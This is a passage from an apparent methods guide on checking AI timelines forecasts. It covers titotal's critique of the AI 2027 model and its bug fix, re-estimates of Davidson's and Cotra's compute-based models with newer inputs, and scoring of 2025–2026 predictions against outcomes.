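The model changed while titotal was reviewing it. Lifland revised it in May 2025, which moved his two medians to February 2029 and March 2030. The new version went on the website in June, after titotal had written most of the review. It went up without an announcement, for which Lifland later apologised. Anyone who compared the April text with the June code would have found an 18-month discrepancy in the first method, caused by the revision rather than by a bug or a misreading.

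Smaller edits to the write-up matter too. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a copy on the Alignment Forum, keeps the original wording, which says that changing the assumed maximum score on RE-Bench barely affects the forecast. In December 2025 the forecasters added that this holds only within the range they had tried. A reviewer should therefore save dated copies of everything, and should also fix the simulation's starting date. According to titotal, the code seemed to take this date from the computer's clock, which could make the same run give different answers on different days.

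Lifland ran 5,000 simulations for each variant in May and warned that the medians were precise only to a month or two. A rerun within that margin confirms that the published date follows from the code. It doesn't show whether the code is right, but the reviewer can use the working copy to try absurd inputs. One Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. This added 36 doublings, yet the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026 and the median moved only to 2035. The result prompted titotal to look more closely at the curve.

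### Rebuilding the curve from one sentence

The write-up contained almost no equations. It described the faster-than-exponential case in a sentence, as one where each successive doubling takes 10% less time, and titotal worked out what this implies.

Let T₀ be the length of the first doubling and α the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The time needed for n doublings is a geometric series:

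t(n) = T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + … + T₀(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ = (T₀/α) × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ]

As n grows without limit, the bracket approaches one, so infinitely many doublings take only T₀/α. With α at 0.1, that is ten times as long as the first doubling. With T₀ at 4.5 months, it is 45 months, from March 2025 to December 2028. Neither the starting horizon nor the target appears in T₀/α.

Solving for the horizon H at time t, from a starting horizon H₀, gives

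H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With α at 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6, so H becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero at 45 months. After that the formula has no meaning, and titotal got a complex number when they used it to calculate the time horizon in 2030.

The published inputs match these figures. The 4.5-month estimate has an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months, which puts the infinite horizon 25 to 90 months away. The 10% has no interval. With the 4.5 months held fixed, the infinite horizon would be 90 months away at 5% and 30 months away at 15%.

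The table applies the formula to both forecasters' targets, leaving out the adjustments for cost and for AI's help with research. A work-year is 2,000 hours.

| Starting horizon | Target | Doublings needed | Months, constant doubling time | Months, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 work-months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 work-years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 | 37 |
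| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 work-months | 46 | 206 | 45 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 work-years | 52 | 234 | 45 |

The forecasters disagree most about the target, which is about eighty times as long for Lifland as for Jurkovic. Using Lifland's target instead of Jurkovic's adds 28 months to the forecast if the doubling time is constant, but less than eight months on the accelerating curve.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected to the nanosecond test. He argued that the forecasters had judged how likely acceleration was for AI that could already do 15-minute tasks, so their probability shouldn't be applied to AI that can do nothing useful. He also thought it acceptable for a model to produce nonsense beyond the point where progress becomes infinite. Lifland's May update to the forecast agreed that the chance of acceleration should depend on the starting horizon, and his revised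 version makes acceleration more likely at longer horizons. titotal had already accepted that a curve with an infinite limit could be a fair approximation over a short period. Mowshowitz's objection invalidates the nanosecond test, but the target also has little effect in the first two rows of the table, which use the forecasters' own inputs.

titotal complained that neither the 15 minutes nor the 10% had a range. The formula shows that these omissions are not equally serious. Halving the starting horizon adds one doubling, which on the accelerating curve delays Jurkovic's target by less than two months, while changing α moves the limit by years. When Lifland gave α a range in May, his medians moved by only a month. That is a weak test of its importance, since a range around the same central value can widen a forecast without moving its median.

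Wider input ranges can even make the median earlier, as a reader of the review pointed out. Suppose nearly all the accelerating runs finish before nearly all the constant ones. Lifland's 45% weight on acceleration then puts the overall median at about the 11th percentile of the constant runs. Widening the ranges makes the fastest constant runs finish sooner, which moves the median earlier.

### The case for acceleration

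The forecasters had some evidence that doubling times were getting shorter. METR found a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024–2025, compared with seven months for 2019–2025. But this evidence comes from few data points, and titotal replied that it could equally reflect a one-off improvement or a switch to a faster but constant rate.

They also argued that the gap between finishing a model's main training and releasing it had shrunk, reportedly from seven months for GPT-4 to one month for Grok 3. titotal showed that this supports the opposite conclusion, because if the older models were ready long before their release, the same progress took more time than the release dates suggest. Lifland agreed, and the write-up now marks the argument as mistaken.

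The remaining, conceptual argument is that moving from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this for AI, which learns from large numbers of examples, because examples of short tasks are far more common than examples of long ones. titotal later commented that, far enough along the curve, the time horizon grows from 1,000 to 10,000 work-years in about five weeks, and the formula gives the same figure. AI's help with research cannot explain such a jump, because the model counts that separately, and five weeks is too short for much new hardware or data. Mowshowitz replied that an agent able to sustain its effort for a year has already solved most of what makes a ten-year task hard.

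In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in 2026, Lifland gave his own reason for expecting doubling times to shorten. He expects AI eventually to outperform the best humans on tasks of any length, which would make its time horizon infinite, and a horizon with a constant doubling time never becomes infinite. This is a reasonable case for acceleration at some point, but it doesn't determine when acceleration starts or how strong it is. Lifland had conceded in 2025 that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, and he told AXRP that the original 10% was a crude setting that seemed roughly reasonable.

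### Figures that did not come from the model

The scenario's website showed a graph of past time horizons with a curve rising to a superhuman coder in early 2027. According to the caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the code used 10%. The graph plotted one AI system at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two oldest systems, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the fit look better. titotal searched the code and found nothing that could have produced the graph.

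Lifland explained that the team had drawn a simplified curve, choosing 15% so that it reached a superhuman coder at about the right time. He had planned to plot a real simulation but ran out of time. After titotal's questions, he selected the simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027 and found that the published curve was barely within their range. Members of the team had meanwhile plotted newly released AI systems on the graph and described them as consistent with the forecast. This comparison did not test the model, because the curve was not one of its simulations. However, the mistake had not made the forecast look better than it was, since the new systems would have been slightly above the curve on a correct graph.

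A second mismatch had a different cause. The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, which predicted that AI would reach the level of the best humans in 2026. The simulation instead uses dates the forecasters chose themselves, with 80% intervals of September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. titotal first called the write-up false on this point, but withdrew the word after finding both ranges in one of its tables. Lifland defended adjusting a calculation by judgement but agreed that the text should have made the adjustment clearer. He also accepted that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model, since it was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time horizons.

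titotal's attack on the S-curve itself was less successful. Fitted without restrictions, the curve levels off close to the scores of early 2025, and titotal used this to show that such data cannot reveal where the ceiling is. Lifland answered that the fit put the maximum at about 0.5 when known solutions already scored 1.0, so it deserved no weight. He was right to reject that ceiling. But the forecasters had tested only ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25, all above the 1.5 they counted as success. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have reached it.

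### Running the model backwards

Forecasters rarely run a simulation into the past, but it takes little extra work. titotal did this with the part of the model that represents AI's help with AI research. The code calculated the speed of algorithmic progress as

v = v₀ × (v₁/v₀)^(p/P)

Here v₀ is the speed at the start, v₁ is the speed once a superhuman coder exists, p is the progress made so far and P is the total required. A speed of 1 is the pace of researchers working without AI. With a v₀ of 1.1 and Lifland's v₁ of 8.5, the speed is 3.06 when half the required progress has been made.

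Before the starting date, p is negative, so the speed falls below 1 and approaches zero further back in time. This would mean that researchers once worked more slowly than people without AI. Combined with the model's assumption about hardware, the formula implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster.

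titotal blamed an unjustified equation. The forecasters later found that the code was not doing what they had intended. Only the part of the speed above 1 should have grown exponentially:

v = 1 + (v₀ − 1) × [(v₁ − 1)/(v₀ − 1)]^(p/P)

In the corrected version, the halfway speed is 1.87. The speed settles at 1 when the model is run backwards, as expected for researchers with no AI help. A reader of the review suggested nearly the same fix in June, but the correction did not appear until December. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the bug shifted the median by about nine months.

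Rebuilding the model from the text might not have caught this error. The write-up describes the rate of progress as rising exponentially from its starting value to its final one, which fits the faulty formula at least as well as the intended one. titotal noticed the symptom because running the model backward produced a number that could be compared with something the forecasters had written elsewhere.

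A larger error was in the model's structure. The original assumed that doubling the speed of research doubles progress, but the easiest discoveries come first, so each further gain takes more effort. Peter Johnson, an earlier critic who never published a long review, helped Lifland see this. Correcting it in May moved the median by 13 months in the first method and eight in the second. According to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, all the repairs prompted by Johnson and titotal moved Lifland's median in the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The May revision accounts for 18 of those 27 months, and the bug accounts for the other nine.

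The backward run can also be compared with METR's measurements. When titotal plotted the first method with its central inputs, the accelerating curve missed the past data badly, while the supposedly constant one came closer. AI's help with research makes the second curve accelerate too, which the write-up had not made plain. As titotal acknowledged, the test is limited because a run with central inputs is not the same as the median of thousands of runs.

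Mowshowitz answered that the acceleration lies in the future, so the curve doesn't need to fit the past. Lifland gives some weight to how well the curve fits the past, but says his belief in eventual acceleration barely depends on it. Their position is coherent, but in the original model the acceleration started in the same month as the simulation, and nobody gave a reason for that date. The May version spreads the start over a range of time horizons.

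Past data cannot show which curve is right. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to the eleven points in METR's series. The curves were almost indistinguishable up to 2025, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that could each be defended with a plausible story, and their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never. METR's simple constant trend reached Jurkovic's target in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035.

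### Does a flawed model still help?

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, thanked titotal for the corrections and paid a $500 bounty. They first commented that the critique would not significantly change their overall median, then edited the comment to say that it might. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. The later and longer *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* rejects most of the criticisms and denies that the mistakes make the model "bad".

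The forecasters' main defence was that theirs was the least bad timelines model available, and that publishing it showed their reasoning and gave others something to criticise or improve. They wanted more data behind each part but thought a model limited to well-measured quantities would leave out things that matter. One reader replied that being the best available does not make a forecast good enough to use. On this view, adjustable inputs that match the forecasters' intuitions are evidence only that informed people have those intuitions. Lifland agreed that the number of such inputs was a reason for distrust. He had tried not to tune them to his existing beliefs but thought he probably had done so to some extent. The forecast now carries a disclaimer that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

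The model also influenced the scenario less than many readers assumed. The team wrote the two in parallel, and Kokotajlo had chosen 2027 based on his own median and a cruder early calculation. By publication his median had moved to 2028. Reproducing the published model therefore cannot recover the reasoning behind the year in the title. A reviewer should ask how a headline date was chosen before spending weeks on the code.

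Mowshowitz praised the substance of the review but thought titotal was holding a forecast about people and technology to the standards of physics. He argued that people have to make decisions anyway, and that the alternative is usually a guess with no stated reasoning. He thought the criticisms changed the likely date but not the basic picture. Someone working on AI governance argued similarly that carrying on as normal is also a bet, and that if AI does arrive early, having done nothing could be much worse than having prepared too soon. titotal was concerned that people were basing life decisions on a toy model that looked like rigorous research.

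Both sides have a point, because the model's usefulness depends on the decision. METR's constant trend is enough for someone who only needs to know whether superhuman coders could plausibly arrive within ten years. Choosing between a plan for 2027 and a plan for 2030 does require this model, and its errors matter for that choice because repairing them moved one median by more than two years. Lifland's medians have kept changing. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced this model, put the full automation of coding three to five years later. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) introduced a variant based on how much AI speeds up coders, in which acceleration matters much less.

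The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that such forecasts need traditional peer review. Mowshowitz replied that titotal's review was peer review. But titotal had meant to ignore the forecast and looked at it only because it kept spreading, so the same bug in a less famous model might not have been fixed. Hundreds of people had commented on the scenario before publication, yet a member of the team recalled that almost none of them looked at the timelines write-up and that nobody raised titotal's objections.

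### Errors in a source paper

A reviewer who rebuilds a model perfectly will still copy any wrong number that the modeller took from someone else. The scaling law in DeepMind's 2022 paper on its Chinchilla language model is a good example. The paper estimated how developers should divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text. One of its three methods fitted this equation:

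L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the model's prediction error, N is its number of parameters, and D here is the amount of training text, counted in tokens (fragments of words). The other letters are constants estimated from experiments.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to replicate that fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered the points from a published graph. The paper's constants fitted these points poorly and disagreed with the results of its other two methods. The stated uncertainty was also implausibly small, since estimates that precise would have required more than 600,000 experiments and the DeepMind team had probably run fewer than 500. Refitting the constants to the recovered data gave roughly 20 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's scale, which agreed with the other two methods, whereas the published constants implied about 70.

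Forecasters use such laws to convert a number of parameters into a compute requirement. For a fixed number of parameters, training on 70 tokens per parameter instead of 20 takes 3.5 times as much computation, or 0.54 OOMs more. At Cotra's growth rate of 0.39 OOMs a year, this delays the forecast by about 1.4 years. Her 2020 report came before the Chinchilla paper and does not contain this error, but every later model that uses the published constants does. Several such models could agree because they share the mistake, so a reviewer should trace each influential input back to the data behind it.

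### AI agents as replicators

AI agents could make all this checking take much less work, and benchmarks suggest that they learned to reproduce results before they learned to replicate them. In CORE-Bench, which Princeton researchers released in 2024, an agent is given a published paper's code and data and has to reproduce its results. The best agent at the time solved 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 78%, or 95% after he corrected errors in the grading.

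OpenAI's PaperBench, from 2025, is closer to replication because agents must reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. The best agent in the original test scored 21%. On a smaller set of papers, researchers with doctoral training reached 41% after 48 hours of work. The agents available in late 2026 are far better, so the 21% score is a poor guide to what a reviewer could now expect.

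Both benchmarks reward agreement with the published result, which is the wrong goal for a review because an agent that matched the AI 2027 model exactly would have reproduced its bug. Giving several agents only the text and comparing their versions of the model would be more useful. For a speed that "rises exponentially" from 1.1 to 8.5, some agents might have calculated a halfway value of 3.06 and others 1.87, and the disagreement would have shown the forecasters which sentence to check against their code.

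## Replacing the inputs and scoring the forecast against data

A reproduced model still contains its original inputs, some of which go out of date within a year or two. Re-estimation means keeping the equations and replacing the inputs with newer or independent values. The reviewer records the date the unchanged model forecasts, then replaces one input at a time, recording the new date and restoring the old value before changing the next input. The reviewer then replaces several inputs at once. Both steps are necessary because the separate effects rarely add up to the joint effect.

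### Davidson's model with newer inputs

In February 2025, John Crox re-estimated Davidson's takeoff model. With its original settings, the interactive version gave a date of about 2040 for full economic automation, the point at which AI could profitably do every task people did in 2020 after at most a year of adapting it to the work. Astral Codex Ten gives Davidson's median as 2043, so a reviewer should measure changes from the date their own copy of the model produces, not from a date in a summary.

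Crox first replaced the growth rates. In Davidson's settings, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. In Epoch AI's data as of early 2025, physical training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year and methods were becoming three times as efficient each year. Crox combined these into effective compute growth of about 12-fold a year.

Crox then replaced the compute requirement. Davidson had estimated that full automation would take 10³⁶ FLOP using 2022 methods. Crox instead started from existing AI. He assumed that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and he estimated their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP. Davidson thought that going from 1% of tasks to all of them would take six OOMs. Crox followed Davidson's curve up from 2.5% and got a requirement of 2 × 10³² FLOP, almost four OOMs below the original.

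| Inputs replaced | Full automation | Years from the model's start in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2040 | 18 |
| Growth rates | Late 2034 | 13 |
| Compute requirement | 2032 | 10 |
| Both | Late 2028 | 7 |

Separately, the changes bring the date forward by about five and eight years. Together they bring it forward by 11 years rather than 13 because T = D/g, so faster growth saves less time when the distance is shorter. The effects are closer to multiplicative than additive. The new growth rates cut the wait to 0.72 of its original length and the new requirement cuts it to 0.56, so together they should cut it to 0.40, or 7.2 years, which gives a date of early 2029.

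This also means that each input's share of the change depends on which one the reviewer replaces first. Crox attributed about half of the change to the growth rates. They account for five of the 11 years if the reviewer replaces them first, but only three if second.

The new growth rates shorten the wait less than one might expect. Twelvefold growth is 1.08 OOMs a year, up from 0.40, which would cut the wait by almost two-thirds if the rates stayed constant. In the model, the wait fell by little more than a quarter. Crox entered the new figures conservatively, and Davidson's model also caps training at 10% of the available computing power, which probably matters. Even with the original settings, this cap slows the growth of physical compute to about 25% a year after 2029, and faster growth reaches the cap sooner. Re-estimating the inputs leaves such a cap in place, whether or not it is right,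 because it is part of the model's structure.

Of the two replacements, the growth rates deserve more trust because they come from measured trends. The 2.5% is a judgement, which Crox admitted was hard to ground in data. He pointed to METR's tests, in which the AI systems of late 2024 matched researchers who had about four hours for a task, but that result doesn't give a share of all research tasks. The exact percentage matters less than it seems to, since assuming 1% instead of 2.5% raises the requirement by only 0.4 OOMs, to 5 × 10³² FLOP.

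Crox's headline date was 2030, not 2028. He doubted that spending could keep growing as fast once a company needed hundreds of billions of dollars for its next generation of AI, so he moved the calculation to a spreadsheet and built three scenarios. In the central one, growth in physical compute slows from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold by the early 2030s, methods also improve more slowly, and full automation arrives in 2027 or 2028. The aggressive scenario has no slowdown and assumes that AI could already automate 10% of research tasks in 2024. It puts full automation at the end of 2026, which is now almost ruled out. The conservative scenario assumes that AI could automate only 1% of those tasks in 2024, widens the gap from six orders of magnitude to eight, and puts full automation in about 2035. The mean is roughly 2030, later than the central date because the conservative date is further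 from it than the aggressive date is.

The spreadsheet leaves out Davidson's feedback loop until about the final year, when Crox added the acceleration by hand. It also tracks the automation of AI research, which in Davidson's model comes a year or two before the automation of the whole economy. The move from 2040 to 2030 therefore reflects new inputs, a new structure and a slightly different target. Only the dates in the table show the effect of changing the inputs alone.

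### Biological Anchors at the measured growth rate

In his 2026 retrospective, Alexander applied Crox's comparison to Cotra's model. By his account, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. He describes the gap to transformative AI as about 12 orders of magnitude. Closing that gap would take 12/log₁₀(3.6), or 21.6 years, at the expected rate and 11.7 years at the actual rate.

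These growth rates differ from Crox's 2.5 and 12. The faster rates, 10.7 and 12, are easy to reconcile. Both men assume that methods improve threefold a year, but Crox multiplies this by growth in physical compute of about 4, and Alexander by 3.6. Epoch AI's figures are consistent with either, since its growth rates for spending and for hardware multiply to about 3.5, while its direct count of training compute gave 4.6. Over 12 orders of magnitude, the choice between 10.7 and 12 changes the wait by about half a year.

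Cotra forecasts an early burst of spending, in which the cost of the largest training run rises from about $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025. Her effective compute grows about 3.8-fold a year during that burst and about 2.5-fold a year afterwards, at her steady rates. Alexander's 3.6 is therefore close to her forecast for the early 2020s, and Crox's 2.5 is close to her forecast for the decades that follow. The slower rate matters more because only it is consistent with her date. From 2020, a gap of 12 orders of magnitude closes in 2050 at 2.5-fold annual growth but in 2042 at 3.6-fold.

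The diagnosis also depends on the baseline. The table replaces her rate of algorithmic progress (about 1.3-fold a year) with the threefold rate, and her growth rate for physical compute with 3.6-fold a year.

| Inputs replaced | Years to close 12 OOMs, from a 2.5-fold baseline | Years, from a 3.6-fold baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 22 |
| Algorithmic progress | 16 | 13 |
| Physical compute | 18 | 18 |
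| Both | 12 | 12 |

Alexander concludes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to today's forecasts. That is right from his baseline, because correcting physical compute as well removes only about one more year. From the slower baseline, physical compute matters almost as much as algorithmic progress. Cotra was nearly right about spending and hardware up to 2025, but she expected a slowdown after that.

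Nobody knows yet whether the slowdown has begun. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. But in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's best guess was that no leading company had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The team was extremely uncertain because companies no longer publish the size of their training runs.

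### The source of the slow rate

The image-recognition study behind Cotra's rate was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six open-source networks, dating from 2012 to 2019, until each matched AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, and the trend across the networks was a halving of the required computation every 16 months. Cotra also had a secondhand summary of an older study, which found halving times of 13 to 36 months across six fields.

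She then lengthened the halving time to between two and three years for most anchors. She argued that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system that nobody has built, and that such a system might need several separate advances. She wrote that many readers would want to change this adjustment and that some would shorten the halving time instead.

The error therefore has two parts. At Cotra's steady rates for spending and hardware, closing a gap of 12 OOMs takes 31 years with her halving time, 24 years with the 16 months in her source, and 16 years if methods improve threefold a year. Her adjustment to the source's figure added nearly seven years, and the source's figure added about eight. Two critics had warned about this input by 2022, but checking it against the source would have exposed only about half of the error.

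The source's rate was too slow because it measured the compute needed to match an old standard, a problem Christiano's chess example illustrates. Astral Codex Ten estimates that measured rates differ by a factor of ten between such easy tasks and hard ones.

### The rate is still in dispute

More data have not settled the question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models that took different tests on a single capability scale. With training compute held fixed, capability rose by about 0.297 units a year. Each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute corresponded to 0.168 units of capability. Dividing the first number by the second and taking the exponential gives a yearly gain equivalent to multiplying compute by about six.

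That last step magnifies any error. The team's range for the yearly rise is 0.1 to 0.5 units, which means gains of 1.8-fold to 20-fold if the other number is exact. For frontier models alone, their central estimate is ninefold, with a range of threefold to 40-fold.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) collected several other estimates of this input for a model of whether AI progress could accelerate without more computing power or more researchers. He found that the estimates differ by a factor of ten, and this input contributes more to the uncertainty of his result than all the other inputs combined. The table shows how a gap of 12 OOMs would change under some of the alternative estimates if physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year.

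| Estimate | What the researchers measured | Gain a year | Years to close 12 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Image recognition, with her adjustment | 1.3-fold | 18 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image recognition at a fixed score | 2.5-fold | 13 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 12 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, all models | Capability across many benchmarks | 6-fold | 9 |
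| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, frontier models | The same, at the frontier | 9-fold | 8 |

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Benchmark scores of finished models reflect improvements that developers make after pretraining, while the 2024 estimate covers pretraining only. Tadepalli is interested in a third quantity, the fall in the computation needed to run a trained model, because he is asking how many AI researchers a company could run at once. He puts most emphasis on an estimate of about 3.2-fold a year, inferred from prices. A reviewer who uses the latest estimate without checking which quantity the forecast requires may end up with a number that measures something else.

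Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, broke past algorithmic progress down into individual innovations and found that two of them could account for most of the gain between 2017 and 2023. These were the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and training text. Both help more in larger training runs. The compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year over the same period, so what looks like steady progress in methods may largely be a by-product of larger budgets.

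According to Tadepalli's summary of their figures, scale-dependent innovations account for a factor of 2,700 between 2012 and 2023, and everything else for a factor of 2.6, or about 9% a year. This is a problem for any model that adds g(spending), g(hardware) and g(algorithms) as separate terms. The factor of 2,700 is 0.31 OOMs a year, while compute grew by 0.61, so each OOM of compute brought about half an OOM of better methods. If growth in compute now halves but methods keep improving at the old rate, a gap of 12 OOMs would take roughly 18 years to close. If the scale-dependent gains halve too, it would take roughly 24.

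That calculation assumes future innovations will resemble past ones, which may not be true. If the calculation is right, a limit on training compute would slow progress more than the usual models imply, which matters for policy.

### Inputs from a forecasting tournament

A reviewer can also take inputs from people who had no part in building the model. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk, the XPT, with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which Hadshar wrote with the institute, uses the superforecasters' median answers as inputs to Cotra's model and leaves the compute requirement unchanged.

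| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Doubling time of that spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of the requirement through better methods | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2090. The most aggressive inputs within the 90% confidence interval gave about 2065, and the most conservative gave a date after 2100. The probability that someone could afford the necessary compute by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%, with a range from 7% to 32%.

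Hadshar names the doubling time of spending as the largest single cause, and the arithmetic for 2050 supports this. Slower growth in spending shrinks the largest affordable run by 2.1 OOMs, the lower starting budget by another 1.5, and the hardware inputs together by a further 1.9. Faster algorithmic progress offsets up to two OOMs of this, or less if Cotra's limits on that progress apply.

These inputs were independent but poor. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of the most expensive training run was already above the superforecasters' figure for 2024. Their figure for FLOP per dollar was also further from the data than Cotra's, partly because the tournament had asked about retail chip prices, while Cotra had allowed for the discounts that large companies get. None of the tournament's questions matched Cotra's inputs exactly. For algorithms, the participants had forecast progress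 on a single image-recognition task up to 2030, and the exercise extended that rate of progress to the end of the century.

The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but slower progress than Epoch AI did in its Direct Approach, another compute-based model. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, a parallel exercise with that model, lists the superforecasters' range as 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, against Epoch's 0.21 to 0.65.

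The superforecasters would not have endorsed the resulting dates. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but they put the chance at 3.75%, defining transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Their forecasts were also inconsistent, because they gave a lower chance, 3%, of such growth by 2100. More importantly, the tournament had no question about the compute requirement, to which the model is very sensitive. One reader said that changing only the distribution for that requirement to one they found reasonable would bring the median to about 2030.

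### Re-deriving the evolution anchor

The requirement is harder to re-estimate because nobody can measure it directly, but a reviewer can derive an anchor by a second method. Ahuja and Schmidt tried this in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, which they worked on during a two-month mentorship in 2023 and later posted as an unpolished draft. Cotra had multiplied the number of animals by the computation each performs. Ahuja and Schmidt instead started from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun and asked how much computation it could have powered.

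An earlier version of this argument used the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for a computation. Ahuja and Schmidt thought this greatly overstated how efficiently animals compute. They instead converted energy into FLOP at the efficiency of a human brain, which gave an upper bound of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and at the efficiency of a whole human body, which gave 2 × 10⁴⁰. Both are below Cotra's 10⁴¹.

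The bounds do not follow from that description alone. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. If all of it powered 20-watt brains, each running at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, they would perform roughly 10⁴⁷ FLOP over Cotra's 10¹⁶ seconds, a million times the published bound. The pair's spreadsheet must apply some further reduction, perhaps for the small part of sunlight that reaches animals as food, and anyone using the result should check that step first.

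Even if the lower bound is right, it hardly affects the forecast. It lowers the anchor by 0.7 OOMs, which is less than two years of growth at Cotra's rate and about eight months at the measured rate, and the anchor has only 10% of the weight. The exercise is more useful for checking that her figure isn't far too low, which would matter to anyone who treats it as a ceiling.

### Scoring the predictions that have come due

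Forecasts of transformative AI can't yet be scored, but the forecasters and others have also made many predictions about earlier developments. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of such predictions with what happened.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
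| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

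Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, because what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027.

Several of these misses share a cause. Todd explains that AI began to improve faster in 2024, and that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, so one wrong guess produced several errors. He also underestimated how quickly a score can rise when going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

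Other forecasters did well over a shorter period. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median survey forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts for simple computer tasks and software engineering were fairly close, but the one for Cybench, a hacking test, was 20 percentage points too low. Whether forecasters underestimate AI depends on the group, the subject and how far ahead they are forecasting.

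The AI Futures Project scores its *AI 2027* scenario against data and uses the result to make a new forecast. For each measure, it divides actual progress by the progress in the scenario, which gives a pace. It then divides the remaining time in the scenario by that pace. In February 2026, it put the overall pace at about 65%. The scenario's takeoff started 21 months after publication and ran through 2027. At 65%, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project then allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

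The 65% depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and the team averaged by category so that these would not dominate. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Using 84% instead of 65% makes the takeoff start about seven months earlier. The score for time horizons also depends on which prediction is used. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a run from the original timelines model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve the team had published on its website.

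By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some of the rise reflects a real change in the data, but the team had also removed predictions for 2025, including the mid-year benchmark scores. One of those benchmarks was a software-engineering test on which progress had been surprisingly slow. The team also now believes that AI was speeding up research less at the scenario's start than it had assumed, so part of the shortfall in that speed-up comes from correcting the starting point rather than from slow progress since. To compare two gradings, a reviewer should score the same list of predictions both times and report any change to the list separately.

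### Checking how much research AI can do

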